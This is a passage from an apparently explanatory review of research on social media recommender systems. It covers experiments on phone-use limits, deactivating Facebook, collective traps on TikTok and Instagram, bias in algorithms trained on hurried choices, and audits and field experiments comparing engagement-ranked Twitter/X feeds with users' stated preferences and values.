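The researchers told people about the bonus three weeks before it started. Anyone who took their habits into account would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. The model predicts a reduction of about 16 minutes a day for people who fully account for their habits, but in the second half of the waiting period people cut down by only about 2 minutes.

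Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended, so they were aware of their habits. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit but pay little attention to it when deciding what to do. So even a user who could describe the problem accurately in a survey might not act on it.

People also predicted their total use fairly well. After being reminded of their recent use of the apps, participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that people who open an app know roughly how their visits tend to go.

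### How much the extra minutes matter

People are close to indifferent about the minutes they would rather not spend. In the model, someone affected by temptation carries on until the last hour is worth $1.09 less than the alternatives. The average unwanted hour costs them about half that, so 24.3 unwanted minutes cost about 22 cents a day. Over three weeks that is $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. For 240 million American users, the loss is about $19 billion a year.

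A company that helped people avoid these minutes would lose a lot of engagement, and each user would gain a little. But the calculation leaves out the effects of months of lower use. People might have more peace of mind, or they might miss their friends. Allcott and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured the full effect on welfare.

### Volunteers and overridden limits

The people in this experiment may not be typical. About 3.3 million people saw the recruitment advertisements, 26,101 clicked on them, and 4,038 completed the first survey. The advertisements didn't mention phones or social media, so they were less likely to attract people worried about their phone use. The researchers also excluded anyone who already used an app to limit their phone use, and these people probably had some of the strongest reasons to want limits. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble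 the adult population in age, sex, education and similar traits, the estimated effect of temptation rose. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences. In addition, 88 per cent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use.

People did override their limits. Applied strictly to their earlier use, the limits would have cut 53 minutes a day, but they actually cut 22. Some of the 31-minute difference may reflect good reasons rather than failures of will, as when someone extends a limit to finish talking to a friend in trouble. The surveys had also guided people through choosing limits, and the authors expect that offering the function without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. Still, the limits were reducing use by 19 minutes a day in the final week, six weeks after the last survey.

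Substitution is a more serious problem. People spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone. They also reported spending about 4 more minutes on the six apps on other devices, though that estimate is less certain. Total screen time may therefore have fallen by only about 6 minutes a day. The bonus did not produce this substitution. A company that saw people limiting its app could not tell whether they wanted less screen time or had switched to another feed.

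People who say they want to use an app less may be planning too strictly or giving the respectable answer, so their wish doesn't prove that using it is a mistake. One way to check is to ask them how they feel after they have cut down. With the bonus, an index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. With the limits, the index rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

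People who had said beforehand that they wanted to restrict their use improved two to three times as much as others across all the survey measures, including feelings of addiction. That is some reason to trust people's plans. It supports giving those who want to cut down a way to do so, but is much weaker support for reducing everyone's viewing time.

### Four weeks without Facebook

A limit of an hour a day leaves most of an app's benefits in place. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested the effects of stopping use entirely. They recruited about 1,600 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections.

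Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, the same as with the phone bonus. An increase of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised.

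These effects can't easily be combined into a single score. Someone who thinks citizens should follow the news before an election might count the month as a loss, while someone who cares only about mood would count it as a small gain. A feed designed to maximise wellbeing as measured by a survey could do so partly by keeping people less informed.

After the experiment, people who had left Facebook for a month continued to use it much less, and they asked for less money to stay off it again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual way of valuing a free service, asking people what they would charge to give it up, may overstate its benefit. One possible reason is that people overestimate how much they will miss Facebook until they try living without it. Another is that their first valuation may have been accurate, but a month away weakened their habit and made Facebook worth less to them.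 In either case, the price current users put on a service depends partly on their having used it.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

How much money someone would want for leaving a platform also depends on who else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students chose between keeping their accounts and giving them up for various sums of money, knowing that the researchers might carry out their choices.

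The students first valued leaving alone. They then valued leaving if the researchers had also offered to pay every other participating student at their university to leave. Last, they chose whether all participating students, themselves included, should leave together. In that case the researchers would pay the others whatever they had asked for, and the student making the choice might receive money or have to give some up. The average answers were:

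| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would have to be paid $55 | Would have to be paid $47 |
| The student, when others have been offered payment to leave | Would have to be paid $39 | Would have to be paid $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would be better off if nobody did.

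The first and last rows compare using the app with different alternatives. The price of leaving alone is the value of using TikTok while others use it, minus the value of not using it while others do. The last row compares using TikTok with a world in which nobody has it. If being left out is unpleasant, that alone raises the first figure. Taken at face value, the TikTok averages imply a cost of being left out of $55 + $24 = $79, and the Instagram averages imply $53. When the researchers asked active users why they were still on the platform, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

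A student who would like TikTok to disappear can be acting sensibly, with no lack of self-control, when she opens it every day, and a limit on her own use would make her worse off. The phone experiment would not have detected this problem, which differs from the one Kleinberg and colleagues model, of users continuing on impulse.

The researchers also considered whether students simply disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones, by repeating the procedure with 272 users of map apps. The value of these apps also fell when students considered everybody giving them up, but it remained large and positive, so the method doesn't make every product look unwanted.

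There are stronger reasons to doubt the exact sums. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, so the trap remains, but the average sums might well be different in the full group. The joint deactivation also depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and students on average thought this had a 45 per cent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram even less, so doubts about recruitment probably didn't create the result.

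A recommender that learns from individual behaviour can't detect this kind of trap. The student opens the app, watches videos and returns the next day, just as she would if she were glad the app existed. Asking her whether she would miss her account doesn't help, because she would say yes either way. The company would have to ask what she would prefer if other people's use changed too, and even then a better ranking might not solve her problem.

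More recent publications add little new evidence. Brookings (2026) presents the trap as a finding about the college students in the experiment. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) restate their phone results for policymakers in *Digital addiction*, and Brookings' *Digital addiction* summarises them as showing that addiction drives about a third of social media use. That figure comes from the 2020 experiment and the model fitted to it, so the briefs do not independently confirm it.

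### Algorithms trained on quick choices

People may also choose badly because they choose quickly, even when they neither want more nor fear missing out. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied how the speed of a choice affects prejudice, and what happens when an algorithm learns from those choices.

The researchers asked 981 people to pick four films from recommendations that appeared to come from strangers. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned each recommender a name that suggested a race and gender, so the name carried no information about the film. In half of the conditions, people were put under time pressure, with five minutes to choose and a clock counting in milliseconds. In the other half, they had fifteen minutes and a slower clock.

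People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the person recommending it seemed to belong to their own group, against a base rate of about 18 per cent. When people had more time, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by a person's own group 2.7 positions higher than other films, while the other algorithm ranked them about 1 position higher.

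In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the participants' choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimated favouritism was slightly lower when they were in a hurry. Yet algorithms trained on their hurried choices favoured white men's recommendations by 3.3 positions, and those trained on their unhurried choices did so by 1.9. The experiment shows that an algorithm can display a bias that is hard to detect in its training data, but it is weaker evidence that haste makes people more biased.

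An algorithm can have this effect because it ranks by averages. Suppose people pick 18 per cent of films recommended by their own group and 17 per cent of otherwise identical films recommended by others. Nobody watching one person choose four films would notice the difference, but an algorithm that sorts by the expected rate will put every film recommended by the person's own group above its counterpart.

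### The comparison on Facebook

To see whether this happens on a real platform, Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts, with its People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to. The researchers therefore expected News Feed, which learns from the quicker behaviour, to be more biased.

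In the United States, 662 users shared their screens over video calls. Research assistants noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who posted. The users rated how much they wanted to see each of those people's posts, without knowing that the study was about race. Then 436 of them went through their first 60 friend suggestions in a similar way.

Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher. For friend suggestions, the researchers detected no difference and could rule out an advantage larger than about 0.19 positions. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 positions higher. The estimate for friend suggestions was again close to zero, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage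 of up to 0.84 positions.

The US users' ratings did not favour posts by people of their own race, so the bias in News Feed doesn't seem to reflect what they said they wanted. They may have hidden a preference, but that would have been difficult to do over dozens of posts, and none of the 50 people whom the researchers asked about the study's purpose mentioned race.

The comparison can't show that quick choices caused the difference, because the two algorithms also rank different things for different purposes, and Facebook doesn't publish how they work. The researchers also asked different questions about posts and suggested friends. They asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. The film experiment isolates time pressure much better, and the audit shows that the pattern we would expect from that experiment exists at a realistic scale.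 Politics may be an exception, since people often react to posts from the other side.

If the explanation is right, it strengthens the case for giving more weight to deliberate actions. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about their behaviour online and found that people consider some actions much more carefully than others, even on a single platform. A company could ask its own users the same questions.

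The paper also proposes correcting the bias directly. A company would ask a small sample of users to rate posts and use the answers to predict where clicks and ratings diverge. If two kinds of post get the same ratings, but users click on 12 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other, the company could add two percentage points to the predicted click rate of the second kind before ranking. It wouldn't need to know anyone's race or religion, provided that the data it already uses distinguish the two kinds of post. The correction assumes that the ratings are unbiased, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Where nobody trusts the ratings, the company could estimate the bias from the gap between quick actions and slower ones.

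### Choosing from a ranked list

A ranking algorithm learns from people's choices and also influences them, since people tend to choose from the top of a list. In another experiment, Agan and colleagues gave some people a randomly ordered list of films and others a list ordered by the algorithm trained on hurried choices. People who chose from the algorithm's list favoured their own group more than those who chose from the random list.

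Data from some of the Facebook users suggest a similar build-up. Posts by people of the user's own race made up 44.7 per cent of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9 per cent of the last ten that they had reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because the ranking puts posts by people of other races at a disadvantage and users' choices from that ranking add to it. The recorded reactions exclude behaviour such as reading a post to the end, so the last figure may not describe everything users paid attention to.

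If Facebook trained its next model on those reactions without correction, it would be treating the whole 59.9 per cent as evidence of what users like, although the previous ranking caused part of it. Counting clicks more accurately would not remove this error. A company can estimate the effect of position by showing a small share of users the same items in random order, and can then adjust the rest of its data. Engagement falls somewhat during the test because those users see a worse list.

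Ratings can suffer from a related problem, since a number that people have just seen may pull their answers towards it. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students to value TikTok and Instagram, they started each student with a randomly chosen offer, and later checked that their results held up after correcting for its influence. Many services display a predicted or average rating beside a film and later ask viewers for their own. If the displayed rating influences the answer, the service will partly be recording its own prediction as the viewer's opinion. A company that wants ratings to correct its click data would do better to collect at least some of them from people who haven't seen a score.

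## Audits that compare feeds with what users say they want

An audit of a recommender records what it shows real people and compares that with a standard, without access to the company's systems. Agan and colleagues audited Facebook for one bias. Other researchers have audited Twitter, and later X, to measure how closely its feed matches what users say they want to see and what they say they care about.

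Users' own choices partly determine what appears in their feeds. If a user sees mostly angry posts, the ranking may favour anger, or the user may simply follow angry people. Auditors distinguish between these explanations by comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. This comparison doesn't show whether the user wants the angry posts. The user may like them best but have had no way to ask for them, in which case the ranking has helped. To find out, auditors have to ask the user about individual posts.

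### Two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American adults in February 2023. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for each person, and covered the screen while it worked so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements.

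Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged how far left or right the tweet leaned, whether it attacked the author's opponents, and whether it made them think better or worse of each side. The question about preference began "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like" and then named the tweet, according to the study's preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). People could answer yes, no or indifferent. They could repeat the exercise up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 sets of answers.

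For each person, the researchers averaged the answers for each feed and took the difference, which they report in standard deviations of the chronological averages. If people's chronological feeds follow a bell curve from least to most angry, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations moves a feed from the middle to the 68th percentile.

| Measure | Effect of Twitter's ranking (standard deviations) | A middling chronological feed would move to |
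|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 | 68th percentile |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 | 77th percentile |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | 61st percentile |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | 55th percentile |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | 59th percentile |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | 59th percentile |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 | 43rd percentile |
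| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 52nd percentile |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 43rd percentile |

Twitter's experiments had already shown that people spend longer on the platform with the engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. In the survey, users preferred the ranked tweets only slightly, by less than we would expect if time spent were a good guide to what people want. They also wanted the ranking's political tweets less than the latest political tweets from accounts they had chosen to follow. Some of this difference may arise because the ranked feed can include tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow.

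Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings keep users coming back. The feed did make people happier, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious. Engagement ranking seems to select for strong feelings in general, though anger rose the most.

GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the tweets' emotions and politics, and its labels gave the same overall pattern as the users' judgements. The significant results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The sample is a weaker point. Participants were younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national election survey. Of the participants, 53 per cent were aged 18 to 34 and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 33 and 43 per cent in the survey. About three in ten of the sessions that people agreed to start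 produced no usable data, because the extension failed, people gave up, or they missed attention checks.

### A feed ranked by users' own answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no, and kept the ten with the most points, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and contained fewer attacks on political opponents.

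The simulated feed, built from what users said they wanted, was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Suppose a left-leaning user is shown four hostile tweets, two by people on the left attacking the right and two by people on the right attacking the left. She says she wants to see the first two but not the others. A feed built from her answers has half as many hostile tweets, and all of the remaining ones attack people she already disagrees with. Roughly the same thing happened in the audit, where attacks on the reader's own side fell and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers also found no significant difference between the simulated feed and Twitter's in how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

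On Facebook, by contrast, the posts people most wanted to see favoured their own race less than News Feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice, while racial favouritism online comes more from quick reactions. If so, a company that replaced clicks with survey answers would reduce some biases and reinforce others.

The simulated feed kept ten tweets from a pool that averaged between 17 and 18, since 2.35 tweets on average appeared in both original feeds, whereas a platform ranks thousands of candidates. Many users might welcome a polite post from the other side, but such posts may have been scarce in a pool that Twitter's algorithm had supplied half of. The audit therefore doesn't show that a real feed ranked by stated preference would cut people off from opposing views.

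The researchers also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents, rather than at random. This greatly reduced hostile tweets and avoided the extra exposure to the user's own side. The feed still matched stated preferences equally well, because the rule only chose between tweets to which a user had given the same answer. However, the researchers chose this rule without any user having asked for it.

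### Comparing feeds with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's ranking with what users said mattered to them in life, which may have little to do with what they want to see at a given moment. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The users stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, protecting nature and the security of society. A browser extension collected their For You feeds, which X ranks, and the posts from accounts they followed.

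A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values in each post. The researchers then estimated whether posts from followed accounts were more or less likely to gain from the ranking when they expressed each value. Posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and upholding tradition gained most. Posts about caring, being dependable and protecting nature were less likely to gain.

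Finally, they compared the order in which each person ranked the values with the order in which X favoured them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Take a woman who puts caring first, followed by nature, tradition and security. If X favoured security most, followed by caring, nature and tradition, the correlation would be −0.2. The average correlations in the study were:

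| Person's values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values common in posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking favours | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they reply to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their priorities, but X then ranks posts from those accounts in an order that runs slightly against those priorities. For Democrats, the mismatch is about as large as in the invented example. For Republicans, the correlation is close to zero, and when the team repeated the study it was +0.037, compared with −0.199 for Democrats. The finding about Democrats is therefore fairly secure, but the paper's claim that the ranking works against both parties' values is not. *Why social media algorithms feed you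 posts you dislike*, the researchers' popular article in Fast Company Middle East, describes the mismatch as more than four times greater for Democrats. That ratio means little because the smaller number is close to zero and changes sign in the replication.

A mismatch with someone's values also doesn't prove that they dislike their feed. A man who cares deeply about nature may open X for the football. Someone who ranks security highly may not enjoy a stream of posts about crime, even though a language model would label those posts as expressing that value. Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets and found that they slightly preferred the ranked ones overall. The same feed could match people's values poorly and still show them tweets they slightly prefer.

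### The evidence that replies cause the mismatch

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did during the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the study, reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, which is wrong for likes and reposts. Replies, by contrast, had almost no relation to people's values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative.

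Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. In a hundred actions, seven replies at 13.5 points each would add 94.5 points, and ninety-three likes at half a point each would add 46.5. If the system's predictions matched this pattern, about two-thirds of the score would come from replies. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop. A Democrat replies to a post that annoys her, the system predicts she will reply to similar posts and moves them up her feed, and she then replies to some of those.

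Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, also supported this account in his response to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts meant to provoke anger) and that angry replies had caused people to see more of it. X had recently multiplied the predictor's influence by fifteen for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His role put him in a position to know this, but he did not publish data.

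The study's evidence is weaker than the popular article suggests. The article calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but the paper presents the loop as a possibility that still needs testing. The team had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the comparison rests on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. The weight of 27 also comes from code that Twitter published a year and a half before the team collected the feeds.

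The sizes of the correlations don't fit well either. Democrats' replies had a correlation of −0.070 with their values, much weaker than the ranking's −0.229, and their likes and reposts had strong positive correlations. Correlations can't simply be added up, and a feedback loop could amplify a small effect over time, but replies would need a very large influence on the ranking to explain the mismatch. For Republicans, all three actions matched their values at least slightly, so their behaviour gives no reason to expect a mismatch.

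The gap between the parties could also have a simpler explanation. X may favour posts about tradition and security for everybody, perhaps because such posts are popular on the platform. Users who put those values last would then get a feed that runs against their values, even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might respond differently to posts they reject, but that he didn't want to speculate. X could test whether replies cause the mismatch by lowering the weight on them for a random group of users and checking whether the mismatch shrinks.

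### Feeds that young adults made for someone else

The audits show what people prefer but not why they click on something else. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 about this gap. In a survey before the interviews, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they would like similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they didn't react to such posts significantly more.

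The researchers interviewed only people with a gap between clicks and coins, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. Their test was also easy to pass, since a person only had to react to a post from a low-quality source and then give that kind of post one coin or none. Anyone who spreads ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts gives six of them a single coin, so even someone with no preference could pass. Of the 38 people who met the other conditions, 34 passed. The visible timer probably contributed too, since haste affected people's film choices in the experiment by Agan and colleagues.

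In the interviews, each participant designed a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They picked and ordered posts from a set of fifteen, explained their choices, and compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement. On average, their feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did, and they put more reliable sources at the top. Eleven of the twenty participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a goal, and five mentioned entertainment.

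Participants mostly attributed the gap to the platforms. They said that controversy attracts reactions, reactions make money, and the most opinionated users react most. One had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more. These theories aren't evidence of how the rankings work, but they show that people don't think of a like as a request for more.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would. The other two said they wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which news outlets were reliable and ended up choosing posts that grabbed attention. If a company had asked these two to rate individual posts, their ratings would have misled it about the kind of feed they wanted.

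The young adults' feeds exposed readers to both political sides about as much as the engagement feed did, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences needn't lead to echo chambers. The task was very different from the Twitter audit's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The researchers had balanced the fifteen posts in advance, and participants were choosing for somebody else. Many people who think an undecided 18-year-old should hear both sides would rather not hear the other side themselves.

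The same distinction applies to *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (Rathje, Robertson and colleagues, 2024), a survey of a nationally representative sample of 511 Americans about what spreads widely on social media and what should. Respondents believed that divisive, negative and outraged posts go viral, and thought that they shouldn't. This is good evidence of what the public would like platforms to promote, but weaker evidence of what each person wants to see, since someone can wish that people argued less and still enjoy watching an argument.

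### What a survey answer measures

A stated preference is a useful check on clicks only if it reflects judgement that the clicks leave out. People had little time for judgement in the Twitter survey. It took about half an hour and covered roughly twenty tweets, including two attention checks, which leaves about 90 seconds per tweet. A political tweet came with about fourteen questions, so people had about six seconds for each answer. That is more time than most people spend deciding whether to like a tweet, but far less than a reflective preference requires. Asking people how angry a tweet made them may also have influenced whether they said they wanted more like it.

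Answers might instead reflect how people like to see themselves, or what they think the researcher hopes to hear. The audit gives some reason to doubt this explanation of its results. Tweets from the two feeds were shown in mixed order, so participants couldn't mark down the algorithm's tweets simply because they disliked algorithms. More importantly, the answers didn't make participants look especially good. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would have asked for more tweets from the other side and rejected attacks on it, but on the whole participants did neither.

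This worry is greater for the young adults, who spent an hour on a video call with a researcher. Kim and colleagues used fictional people partly to reduce it, since participants didn't have to defend their own habits. But this creates another problem, because the method measures what people think is suitable for others.

Researchers can test whether a stated preference is more than self-image by acting on it and seeing how people feel afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But they felt that those based on their ideal preferences were a better use of their time and left them better off, and they were more willing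 to pay for that service and use it again. This suggests that ideals are not only for show, although people's sense of having spent time well may partly reflect self-image too. The lower enjoyment is a drawback, and a company would have to decide how much it matters.

The way users are asked what they want also affects whether they prefer the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others filled in a structured form. Both groups then compared the resulting feed with a baseline. After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed and 29 per cent the baseline. After the form, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When a feed built from users' stated preferences disappoints them, the reason may therefore be that the company asked badly, rather than that they don't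 know what they want.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how much someone would like a post, a limit that the model of Besbes and colleagues helps to explain. A fan who would be delighted by a post and a user who would mildly enjoy it both say yes. Coins show the difference better, because people can put five on one post. Neither method captures preferences about the whole feed well. One of the young adults put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content, and no set of ratings for single posts can express that wish.

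Some users may not have a settled preference. One participant thought that many users don't have a strong preference about their news, and another that a person might feel liberal on some days and something else on others. Such a person would still answer if a company asked what they wanted, but the company would have little reason to trust that answer more than a click.

### Why a snapshot can't show lasting effects

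Both audits recorded feeds at particular moments, so they can't show how months of exposure affect people. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about the other political side straight after each tweet. Those feelings could fade within hours or build up into affective polarisation, a lasting gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other.

The ranking algorithm also influences the chronological feed. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and people who post learn to write the kinds of posts that rank well. If angry posts have ranked well for years, the accounts that people follow will have come to post angrier content too. Comparing the chronological feed with the ranked one would then understate how much the ranking has changed what people see.

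No one has used the feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers day to day. Readers might have grown bored with it after a week or come to value it more, and authors might have started writing for a different audience. Researchers can learn this only by changing people's feeds and following those people over time. One team ran such an experiment for seven weeks with nearly 5,000 users of X, as reported in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

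## Field experiments that change the ranking

An audit can show that people would have asked for a different feed, but not how they would use it or feel about it. Several teams have studied this by changing real users' feeds for weeks or months. Most worked without the platforms' help, either paying people to change a setting or asking them to install a browser extension that alters the feed before it appears.

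### Turning the ranking off and on

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. The researchers detected no change in the users' political attitudes or polarisation.

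That result doesn't show that ranking has no political effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that people who switch a ranking off still see the accounts they followed because of it. To test this, an experiment has to turn the ranking on as well as off.

X made this possible in 2023 because users could choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users to one of the tabs at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Of these, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could compare those who stayed on it with those who left. The other 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and for them the comparison shows the effect of turning the ranking on. The results, in standard deviations, were:

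| Outcome | Turning the ranking on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

(An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5 per cent level.)

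For example, 41 per cent of the people who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Turning the ranking off didn't move opinions back. On an index of all the political questions, the estimate for turning it off is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

The accounts people followed help to explain this. X's ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27 per cent of the feed rather than 22) and fewer by news organisations (11 per cent rather than 27). People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds had a higher share of posts from conservative accounts, by 9 percentage points, than the feeds of people who had never switched.

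The two groups may also differ in traits that the researchers didn't measure and so couldn't adjust for, such as a wish for control. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, but the results held up after the researchers adjusted for such traits. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. X has since replaced the ranking model that participants used.

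The first and last rows of the table bear on whether engagement is a good objective. The ranked feed got people to use X more, but their wellbeing didn't measurably improve. General wellbeing questions may not be sensitive enough to detect the value of some extra minutes on an app, so this is only weak evidence that the minutes were worthless.

### Five alternative rankings

A chronological feed drops engagement without putting any other measure of value in its place. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings that do. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two themselves. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, with 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Whenever a participant opened one of these sites on a computer, a browser extension sent the first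 posts in the feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. A control group of 2,729 people went through the same server and got their feeds back unchanged. The five rankings were:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as reasoned, curious, compassionate or respectful.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats, scaremongering and moral outrage.
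- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with others chosen largely because they contradict political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of what a person saw.

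None of these completely abandons engagement ranking. The first two only reordered posts the platform had already selected, moving each by about 15 places in a list of 50, and the others kept most of the platform's selection. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by adjusting an engagement ranking rather than by abandoning it.

### A small fall in polarisation

The researchers measured affective polarisation by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends on each side. Averaged over the five rankings, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap in warmth towards the two sides fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in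 the United States, so the fall would undo two and a half years of growth. The point estimates showed a reduction for all five rankings, but only *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* and *Add News* had significant effects on their own.

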